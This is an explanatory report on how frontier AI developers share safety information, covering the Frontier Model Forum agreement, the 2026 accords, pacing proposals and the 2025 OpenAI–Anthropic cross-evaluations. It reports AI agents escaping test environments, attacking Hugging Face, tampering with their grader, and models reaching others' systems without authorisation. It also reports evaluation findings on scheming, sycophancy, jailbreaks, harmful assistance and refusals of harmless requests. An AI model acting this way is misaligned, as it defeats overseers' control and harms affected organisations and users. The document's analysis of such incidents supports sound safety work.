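# Safety information sharing and close partnerships among AI developers: benefits and risks

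## What AI developers share about safety, and through which arrangements

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and also sell computing power to some of the others. These companies compete for customers, engineers and capital, but they also tell one another about flaws in their models and warn one another of attackers. Since autumn 2026, several have been working on common standards.

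AI developers share safety information, which is knowledge that helps make AI systems safer, such as known flaws, observed attacks, test results, incidents and protective methods. People who follow the industry disagree about how much of it competitors should exchange. Some want developers to share more and work together closely. Some would keep the sharing narrow and the partnerships few, since every channel takes up staff time and may reveal commercial secrets. Others think competitors should not coordinate on safety at all. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether closely linked companies learn faster or merely repeat each other's mistakes, and partly about incentives, because a company considers its own sales and reputation when deciding what to share.

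### Why competitors need each other's findings

Developers build frontier models on similar designs, train them on overlapping collections of text and code, and use similar methods to teach them to refuse dangerous requests, so a weakness found in one model is worth looking for in the others. For example, someone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, has good reason to try it on other companies' models. Similarly, when a company bans a user for trying to write malware with its model, that user can open an account with a competitor the same day, and only the first company knows what the user was trying to do.

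In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents in which their models reached beyond the test environment. 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source code, during a safety test. A developer with a detailed account of a competitor's incident can check its own test environments for the same gap. This helps only if the incidents share a cause, which nobody can determine until the companies compare details.

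Developers also have reasons to withhold safety information. Reporting a flaw means admitting that their model has one. If details of a jailbreak leak while being shared with a competitor, malicious users can exploit them. Warning a competitor that a model has become good at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, also reveals how capable the model is. Developers are probably least reluctant to share when the same outsider could harm them all, as with distillation, the training of a model on another company's outputs.

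### Sharing, reporting and response

Discussions of AI incidents often run three activities together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief of May 2026, sets them apart. The Forum is an industry body that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its comparison uses four dimensions:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
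|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, ahead of any particular event | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, from the moment someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Many ways; each party gives and receives | Usually one way, from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Letting an authority know and oversee | Containing the damage and repairing it |
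| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive the reports | The developer's own teams and the parties affected |

Suppose a developer notices that a user has gotten its model to give real help with a dangerous pathogen. The security team closes the account, fixes the filter and works out what the user obtained, which is incident response. If the case meets a legal threshold, the company notifies the designated authority, which is incident reporting. Its researchers then describe the pattern of prompts to their counterparts at other companies, who try it on their own models. Only this last step is information sharing, and without it the same prompts may keep working on other companies' models.

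The distinction matters most for small events. Near misses, false alarms and odd behaviour in testing will often fall below any sensible threshold for a formal report, yet they can be the earliest signs of a serious problem. The Frontier Model Forum wants these events shared through voluntary channels. It warns against broad reporting duties, which could overwhelm an authority with trivial notices, and against any rule that makes taking part in a sharing forum trigger a duty to report. It argues that companies will sensibly share less if they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss.

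The argument is plausible, and it also suits the Forum's members, who would rather tell each other about a near miss than tell a regulator. A regulator could reply that a private channel with no reporting duty makes it easy for companies to keep bad news among themselves. Which concern matters more depends on how candid companies are when outsiders can't see what they share, and there is little public evidence on that for AI.

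### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has been responsible for setting up secure channels for safety information since its launch in July 2023, but a signed agreement took twenty months. Before then, it took the smaller step of making sure researchers at the other companies were notified when Anthropic published several jailbreak vulnerabilities and when OpenAI published reports on the malicious users it had caught. Over roughly a year, its staff also worked with the members' experts and lawyers on what firms could exchange and what legal protections they would need. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* made the agreement public in March 2025.

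All the member firms signed. As of May 2026 there were six of them: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among them. In the first stage the members shared only with one another. The scope is narrow by design, on the theory that a short list of serious risks brings the right specialists together and spares them irrelevant material. Whatever a company shares must fall into one of three categories:

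- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples are jailbreaks, inputs that an attacker has crafted to mislead a model, and data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. A company might pass on the identity of a suspected attacker, the route of the attack, or technical traces that help others recognise it.
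- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities of the models themselves that could cause harm on a large scale. The Forum lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

Dangerous capabilities, the third category, differ from flaws and threats because they are often by-products of commercially valuable capabilities. Companies want to get rid of flaws and threats, but a model that finds security holes for attackers also finds them for paying customers. Disclosing such a capability reveals a company's progress, so companies will probably be slower to share it than to share jailbreaks.

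The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, nearly all of them restricted in some way to safety or security purposes. A recipient may improve its detection of threats, plan its response to incidents, and design evaluations, including red-teaming exercises in which testers play the attacker. It may strengthen its safeguards, monitor its systems for misuse or abnormal behaviour, and find and repair its own vulnerabilities. It may carry out safety research and write internal safety policies. It may also use the information to develop models if the work is specific to safety, for example by generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap.

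Such limits are hard to enforce, because an engineer who has studied a competitor's account of a training failure cannot set that knowledge aside when she next works on the main model. The limits probably work better against open misuse, such as feeding a competitor's test data into product development, than against this unintended use.

The Forum has reported positively but briefly on the first year. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in 2026, reported that members had exchanged information in the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. According to the update, this had supported members' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also drawn on the agreement to develop practice documents and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or computer security whose answers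 can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Its plans included a trial with frontier companies outside the membership and further channels to governments.

The public can check very little of this. The Forum has not disclosed how many items members exchanged, which firms supplied them, how quickly they were shared, or which fixes followed. It describes the agreement as voluntary and says it enables members to share, so a member could receive information without contributing any and still comply. Outsiders could not tell whether six companies contributed equally in a given year or one contributed everything. Some of the secrecy is clearly justified, since publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of items per category, or the typical time from discovery to notification, without helping attackers, and the public would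 learn far more about the agreement from those figures than from general assurances.

### From published research to coordinated pacing

The agreement is one form of cooperation among several, and they differ in how far they bind a company to its competitors.

Publication is the loosest arrangement for sharing safety information. A developer releases a paper or threat report that anyone may read, without requiring anything in return. The developer decides when to publish and what to include. Small developers, universities and governments benefit along with large competitors. Attackers benefit too, so companies hold back the most sensitive details.

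A shared channel such as the Forum's carries those details to a closed group, though the sender still decides what to share. It requires contracts, secure systems, and recipients with time to read what they receive.

Mutual model testing gives a developer less control over what it reveals. Two companies give each other access to their models and look for faults, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each company sees the other's weaknesses directly instead of relying on the owner's account of them. It may also learn roughly how capable the other's models are.

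Common standards extend cooperation to a company's own decisions. If developers agree on which tests a model must pass before release, each gives up some freedom over when to release its models. Withdrawing also becomes harder, because the company has to explain itself to customers, insurers and politicians who have come to expect the standard.

Coordinated pacing is the closest form of cooperation. Several companies slow or pause capability development so that safety work can catch up, each on the understanding that the others will do the same. This affects the product they compete on. Each company needs some way to verify that the others have slowed down, because one that secretly continues gains the most.

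A company can take up one form of cooperation without the others. For example, firms can adopt a common standard without telling each other about incidents, or share information about jailbreaks without agreeing on any standard.

### Ties and density

Researchers describe networks of firms in terms of ties and density. A tie is a lasting channel through which information, staff time, model access or commitments pass between two companies. Each of the Forum's six members can have ties to the five others. Multiplying six by five counts every tie twice, so there are fifteen possible ties. For *n* firms, the number is *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

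A network's density is the proportion of possible ties that exist. Six companies have 15 possible ties. If they form a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours, there are six ties, the density is 0.4, and a warning needs three steps to reach the company on the far side. If every company deals with every other, the density is 1 and each warning arrives in one step, but each company has five partners whose messages it must read, check and answer. The burden grows quickly with membership, since seven companies have 21 possible ties and twelve have 66.

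The density of the network among the six developers depends on which ties are counted. If membership of the Forum's channel counts as a tie, all fifteen pairs are linked and the density is 1. If only mutual testing counts, and OpenAI and Anthropic are the only pair to have done it, the density is 1/15, or about 0.07. Calling the industry closely or loosely linked is therefore not much use without naming the kind of link. The Forum also acts as a hub, so six links to it can replace fifteen between firms. It can sort messages before forwarding them, but all six firms may miss whatever it overlooks.

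### The arrangements of 2026

Governments and companies announced several new arrangements in the last four months of 2026. These differ considerably in how far they go from publishing safety information toward coordinating the pace of AI development.

The loosest and newest arrangement is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed in December, as LaCasse describes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III had called at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs policy conferences, drafted the text. Principles of this sort state what the signatories think is right, but do not by themselves set up a channel for sharing information between them.

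Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. As with incident reporting, an event triggers the alerts, but they are meant to be shared. In practice, much will depend on what a company decides to call serious. The alerts would also not reach Google and Meta, two of the companies most likely to need them, unless the Forum's channel passed them on.

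More of the large developers back the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with six executives: Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. (Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend). Each also promised to have an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

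Each of the four commitments applies within a single company, so none obliges Google to tell Meta what its auditor found. Together, the companies undertake only to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices as models advance. The Accord's text, much of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Meta already held this position. Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He may have brought this position to the Accord himself, as Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, cites reports that he pitched the Accord at a state dinner and then drafted it.

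No one can enforce the Accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Four of the Forum's six members have therefore agreed to meet under the Accord, which connects six of the fifteen possible pairs of members, a density of 0.4. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures in some form, or had committed to them before. It also quoted doubters, including Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

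The Accord has since gained deadlines. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is weaker, as the companies only "will aim" to have them meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observed on 6 December that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. At the meeting, officials and companies also discussed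 recent AI discoveries in cryptography, and the officials repeated their view that these posed no immediate and widespread threat.

A body that does not yet exist would come closer to true common standards. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reported that the body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. According to 李, that effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang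 publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

The planned authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and certify auditors. The working group has not settled whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, which some in the group consider short of resources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that no one has set out the authority's enforcement powers either. Candidates under discussion for the leading posts include Sriram Krishnan, formerly an AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed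 the White House science office under President Biden. The group has considered Beth Barnes, who heads the evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for scientific adviser.

The hardest question may be which developers to include. The authority would decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, do not expect to be covered in the first round, though they could be later if their models cross the threshold. Some people in the industry fear that three leading companies would create a barrier to entry by writing the tests their challengers must pass. But a standard that covers only those three companies would link three of the fifteen pairs in the hexagon, a density of 0.2, and leave other developers unaffected.

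The three companies hoped to launch a body to certify auditors by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 6 December there was no public sign that they had done so. The Accord's signatories are to hire auditors by 31 December, which may be before the body can certify any. For now, each company picks its own auditor by its own criteria.

Coordinated pacing remains a proposal. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-part plan for slowing the industry down. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which is to give outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, voiced support, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Later that month Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Each company can withdraw its own statement,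 and as of early December no frontier developers had announced a joint agreement committing them to a slower pace.

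## The view that developers should share more and work more closely

Supporters of closer ties argue that competition gives each company a reason to be less careful than it would like, because a company that spends extra months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that did not. They think the companies can only solve this problem together. They expect joint work on safety to uncover more flaws and to build the trust needed for harder commitments, such as slowing down. Three researchers at OpenAI set out much of this argument in 2019, and in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed plans that depend on it.

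### Careful development as a collective action problem

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that a company develops AI responsibly if it keeps the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate and has the evidence to show it. In practice, this means testing systems during development and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project, which takes time and money. The company may also lose the advantages of being first, such as early access to scarce engineers and hardware, or customers who find it expensive to switch later.

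Companies in most industries spend money on safety because customers pay less for unsafe products, courts award damages and regulators set minimum requirements. Askell and colleagues think all these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a model is, and often the developer can't either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Regulators need technical knowledge that few of them have, and companies can move to another country. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but liability and regulation already stop them from cutting safety below a certain point.

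Without that protection, one company can start a race by cutting its testing to release a model sooner. Its competitors expect to fall behind, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same order, but each has a riskier model. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. Some collective action problems benefit the public, such as a price war, in which companies lose and their customers gain. Askell and colleagues want to stop a race to cut safety because it harms the public as well as the companies. They define cooperation as each company keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level, which leaves the companies free to compete on everything else.

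A short formula describes when a company will cooperate. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its competitor cooperating. Its payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cuts corners while the competitor is careful, and *d* if both cut corners. Cooperating is rational when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Cooperation is therefore more likely when companies trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from joint success (a higher *a*) or lose less when a competitor cheats (a higher *b*). It is also more likely when they gain less from cheating (a lower *c*) or when a general race does more damage to all of them (a lower *d*).

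If *a* is 3, *b* is 0, *c* is 4 and *d* is 1, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so the company cuts corners however much it trusts its competitor. Customers might start to avoid companies that skip tests. If that lowers *c* to 2.5, the company will cooperate when it puts the chance of its competitor cooperating above two thirds. If some protection against being left behind also raises *b* to 0.5, a chance above one half is enough. The first case gives reason to doubt that meetings and goodwill can end a race unless something else changes what the companies stand to gain.

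Askell and colleagues assume that the first company to develop a system gains at least a moderate advantage, though they accept that in many markets latecomers do better. Real companies can also cooperate by degrees, cut corners without realising it, or disagree about whether a competitor has kept its word. But companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward good behaviour and punish bad, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter. This benefit shrinks if AI progresses so quickly that the race is effectively decided in one round. It also shrinks when the leaders are close together, because a little cheating can then change who is ahead.

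### Finding a flaw once and fixing it everywhere

The most direct benefit of sharing is that several companies can use one company's discovery. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal paper on how American competition policy could allow joint safety work, Felstead (2025) argues that developers who tell each other about incidents and near misses will repeat fewer mistakes. He also expects developers who exchange methods to duplicate less research and raise the minimum standard across the industry.

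Sharing safety findings could lead to many more models being fixed. Suppose five developers have models with the same flaw, and each has a 30% chance of finding it. If they work alone, an average of 1.5 models get fixed. If they share everything, all five get fixed whenever at least one developer finds the flaw. Provided that their searches are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, which raises the average number of models fixed to 4.2.

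Each additional partner raises the chance of finding the flaw by less than the one before. Two developers who share have a 51% chance, three have 66%, four have 76% and five have 83%. A sixth would raise the chance to 88%. A small group therefore gets much of the benefit, although companies outside it get none.

The 83% figure assumes that developers find flaws independently. This is its most doubtful assumption, since developers who all search in the same way will tend to miss the same flaws. The figure also assumes that every finder reports promptly and that every recipient understands the report and can repair its own model. If each recipient acts on only half of the reports it gets, a developer's chance of protection falls to about 63%, which is still twice its chance when working alone.

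A company that expects warnings from four others may search less hard itself. In this example, each developer's chance of finding a problem could fall from 30% to about 7% before sharing left the five no better protected than they were alone. This wide margin suggests that some free riding would not ruin the arrangement. But the margin applies to the group as a whole, and a company that keeps searching while the others cut back bears most of the burden.

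### When one company's failure harms the others

Supporters also argue that developers share the consequences of a serious accident. They most often cite OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents, most running an unreleased OpenAI model, got out of an isolated test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

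In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that treating the July incident as one company's failure would be a mistake, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier developer to act as though the incident had happened to it. The damage in July was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

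Employees had reached similar conclusions before he published the essay. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 people at the leading developers signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

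In the formula, a shared disaster lowers *d*, the payoff when everyone cuts corners. This effect depends on companies expecting to suffer from each other's accidents, and they may instead gain from small ones. When a chatbot's mistake embarrasses its maker, customers can move to a competitor, which then has little reason to help prevent the next mistake. An accident big enough to prompt emergency regulation, or to damage systems that everyone uses, would hurt the whole industry. Shared harm is therefore a good reason to cooperate on catastrophic risks, but a much weaker one for everyday faults.

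### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

People inside a company may overlook problems that an outsider would notice, because they wrote the tests and know what results to expect. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a remedy in June and early July 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their reports on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the work. The team tested two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two that worked through a problem in writing before answering, o3 and o4-mini. It ran the same tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. In the largest test, a version of Claude played the user and invented unusual situations to see how each model would behave. Another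 Claude model then scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, in nearly all cases without knowing which model it was judging.

The o3 model behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially in helping users who wanted to cause harm. They gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks, making drugs and building spyware, and in most cases a plain request was enough. In a milder case, GPT-4.1, playing an adviser to a risk-averse 68-year-old widow, recommended volatile investments that would roughly triple the firm's fees. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but resisted more.

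Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 at first questioned a user's apparent delusions but began to encourage them after a few more messages. However, o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

OpenAI (2025) ran different tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. One set measured whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on one of these tests, which required the model to protect a secret password. The Claude models also did best when the developer's and user's instructions conflicted. They were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini, although the gap with o3 closed in one scenario after OpenAI corrected its automatic grader's errors.

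OpenAI also asked factual questions without letting the models look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions and were often wrong when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. In tests for scheming (deception in pursuit of a goal), o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Claude Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

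Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better than the other's and had more access to them. Each tested the other's models through the interface sold to software developers, with some outside safety filters relaxed, so the behaviour could differ from what users of ChatGPT or the Claude app would see. The scenarios were deliberately hard, and the results do not show how often the models behave badly in ordinary use. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools did not work well with that model. OpenAI had developed its test of conflicting instructions by attacking its own models and then replayed the same attacks on Claude, which may have favoured Claude.

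The companies' findings were useful but modest. Anthropic reported that it had learned of limitations in its own models and improved its testing tools. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. It valued the confirmation that reasoning models did well, as well as some scenarios it would not have thought of, including tests of whether a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders. It also concluded that common testing tools would make such exercises easier to repeat. These results support the idea that outsiders widen the range of tests, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders find serious flaws the developer did not already know about.

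The timing also limited the benefit, because both companies tested models already released to the public, so any fault had already reached users. Testing before release would be more useful, but a company would then have to show its next product to a competitor.

### From contact to commitment

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's commercial access to its models in a dispute over the terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The two companies still published their results together, but the dispute showed how fragile this sort of access is. A competitor who can test a model for safety can also study it as a product, and a dispute over commercial use can cut off the safety work too.

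Supporters think repeated contact is the way to resolve such disputes. Askell and colleagues write that when one company visibly trusts another, the other has reason to trust it in return, and that a visible loss of trust likewise gives the other reason to trust less. They add that some willingness to forgive can stop a misunderstanding from destroying a relationship. They suggest starting with joint work that is useful in itself, such as shared research and engineering problems. They also suggest more outside oversight and rewards for companies that keep to safety standards.

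Felstead thinks companies should work with one another directly on safety. He values the Frontier Model Forum, but he expects an intermediary to be better at helping companies agree on principles than at joint technical work. Companies that work side by side can make binding commitments, and each gains a stake in how the other behaves. He suggests projects that go well beyond exchanging information. Developers could pool computing power for safety research, which would help smaller companies and protect the work from budget cuts. They could also build models together for use in testing, and agree in advance to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead leaves the details of such agreements to later work, including who pays for the computing power and who declares that a model has crossed the threshold.

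Amodei puts verification ahead of trust. In the first step of his plan, outside evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished models. Banks already work with on-site supervisors in a similar way. A company that can rely on such reports doesn't have to guess whether a competitor is cheating, which can raise *p* even between companies that dislike each other. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November.

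The next step in his plan is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They might set checkpoints. For example, a model able to break into software on its own would have to pass certain alignment tests before its developer could continue. Holland & Knight list other things companies could limit, including the computing power used in training and the use of AI to improve AI. Some of these agreements would need the government to mediate or waive competition law.

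Amodei wants researchers to use the time gained to study current models, which can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weaker models of the time about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes that an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. That depends on how fast alignment research can progress, and no one has good evidence on that yet.

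Other industry statements are similarly conditional. Anthropic had already written, as Lawfare noted, that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

Amodei also describes what he calls a race to the top, in which a company publishes its safety practices and competitors adopt them without any agreement. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take an interest in the practice. This approach relies on competition for staff rather than trust between companies. He admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that a safety-minded company that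 stays in the lead also speeds up the field. His later call for legislation suggests that he doesn't expect setting an example to be enough.

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed giving the central role to a new standards body, led by the United States and modelled on FINRA, as was the later plan for a Standards Authority. Developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that the body would write benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

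Such a body would deal with two weaknesses of the 2025 tests. It could examine models before release without showing them to a competitor, and a commercial quarrel between two companies would not end its access. It would also see every participant's model, so it could check all of them for a flaw found in one. If every company waits the same 30 days, none loses its place by waiting. But as long as participation is voluntary, a company that stays out can release its model up to a month sooner, which is the temptation that Askell and colleagues describe.

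According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), leaders of other companies praised the proposal, including Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed on the need for third-party testing. Fortune (2026) also named Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box as supporters.

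The most prominent supporters run companies that are already ahead. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve their lead, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without taking away their commercial advantage. The leaders would therefore be more likely to keep to an agreement, since they would lose little by it. For the same reason, their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the public would benefit. Companies further behind have more reason to refuse.

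## The view that sharing should be narrow and ties few

People who take a middle position agree that competitors should exchange safety information but doubt that more sharing is always better. They think the value of an exchange depends on what companies share, who receives it and how many partners each company has. Their arguments come from designers of sharing schemes and from research on alliances in older industries.

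In the earlier example of developers searching for the same flaw, each extra partner helped less than the one before. But the sixth partner sends about as many messages as the first, and someone has to deal with them.

### Overload

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a vague mandate can lead companies to share too much and burden each other with "low-value noise". The term refers to information without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. For example, a file of 300 jailbreak prompts is of little use if the sender leaves out which model they worked on, how often they worked and what harm they could do. The Forum also expects vague mandates to cause too little sharing. If nobody at a company is responsible for receiving a certain kind of warning, that warning may never reach the engineers who need it.

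A company with more partners receives more items to check. Suppose six companies each send 50 items a week to each of the others, so each company receives 250. With twenty companies, each receives 950. A team that can check 100 items a week can check 40% of what it receives in the smaller group and 10.5% in the larger one.

What the team misses depends on how it chooses items. The table compares random selection with a filter that keeps 90% of the important items and removes 90% of the rest. Both cases assume that one item in 50 is important.

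| Each company, per week | Six companies | Twenty companies |
|---|---|---|
| Items received | 250 | 950 |
| Important items received | 5 | 19 |
| Important items found at random | 2 | 2 |
| Important items found with the filter | 4.5 | 15.5 |

Without a filter, the fourteen extra partners add nothing. Any 100 items contain two important ones on average, so the team finds two in either group, but it misses 17 in the larger group and three in the smaller. The filter leaves about 29 items a week in the smaller group and 110 in the larger, so the team can check nearly all of them, and the larger group is more than three times as useful. Overload is therefore a good reason to limit the number of partners only if companies cannot filter well.

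Several kinds of filter could help. Senders can share only their most serious items. If each company sends ten a week, each receives 50 in the smaller group and 190 in the larger one. A hub such as the Forum can merge duplicates, so that four reports of the same jailbreak become one entry with four confirmations. It can also send biology items to biology specialists. A standard form with fields for the model, the success rate and any known fix would supply much of the missing context.

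Language models can sort 950 messages in minutes, so reading is probably no longer the main limit. It takes longer to reproduce a flaw on the company's own model, design a fix and check that it has not broken anything else. The figure of 100 makes more sense as the number of items a team can act on. AI tools will probably raise that number too, although they will also help each company find more flaws to report.

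### Close ties in the New York dress trade

A company that avoids overload by relying on a few close partners risks lock-in instead. It may stay with a partner, method or standard because leaving is hard, even when a better one exists. The sociologist Brian Uzzi studied the benefits and dangers of close ties between firms in New York's dress industry, where manufacturers send sewing work to independent contractors.

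*The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (Uzzi, 1996) began with 117 hours of interviews with 43 people at 23 garment firms. The interviewees distinguished between arm's-length deals, which were mostly about price, and close relationships, in which firms trusted each other, shared detailed information and solved problems together. A contractor who knew a manufacturer's style would notice a fault as the garment came together, while a new one would sew what the pattern showed. One manufacturer who was moving production to Asia told only his close contractors, nine months ahead, even though they might have responded by neglecting his orders.

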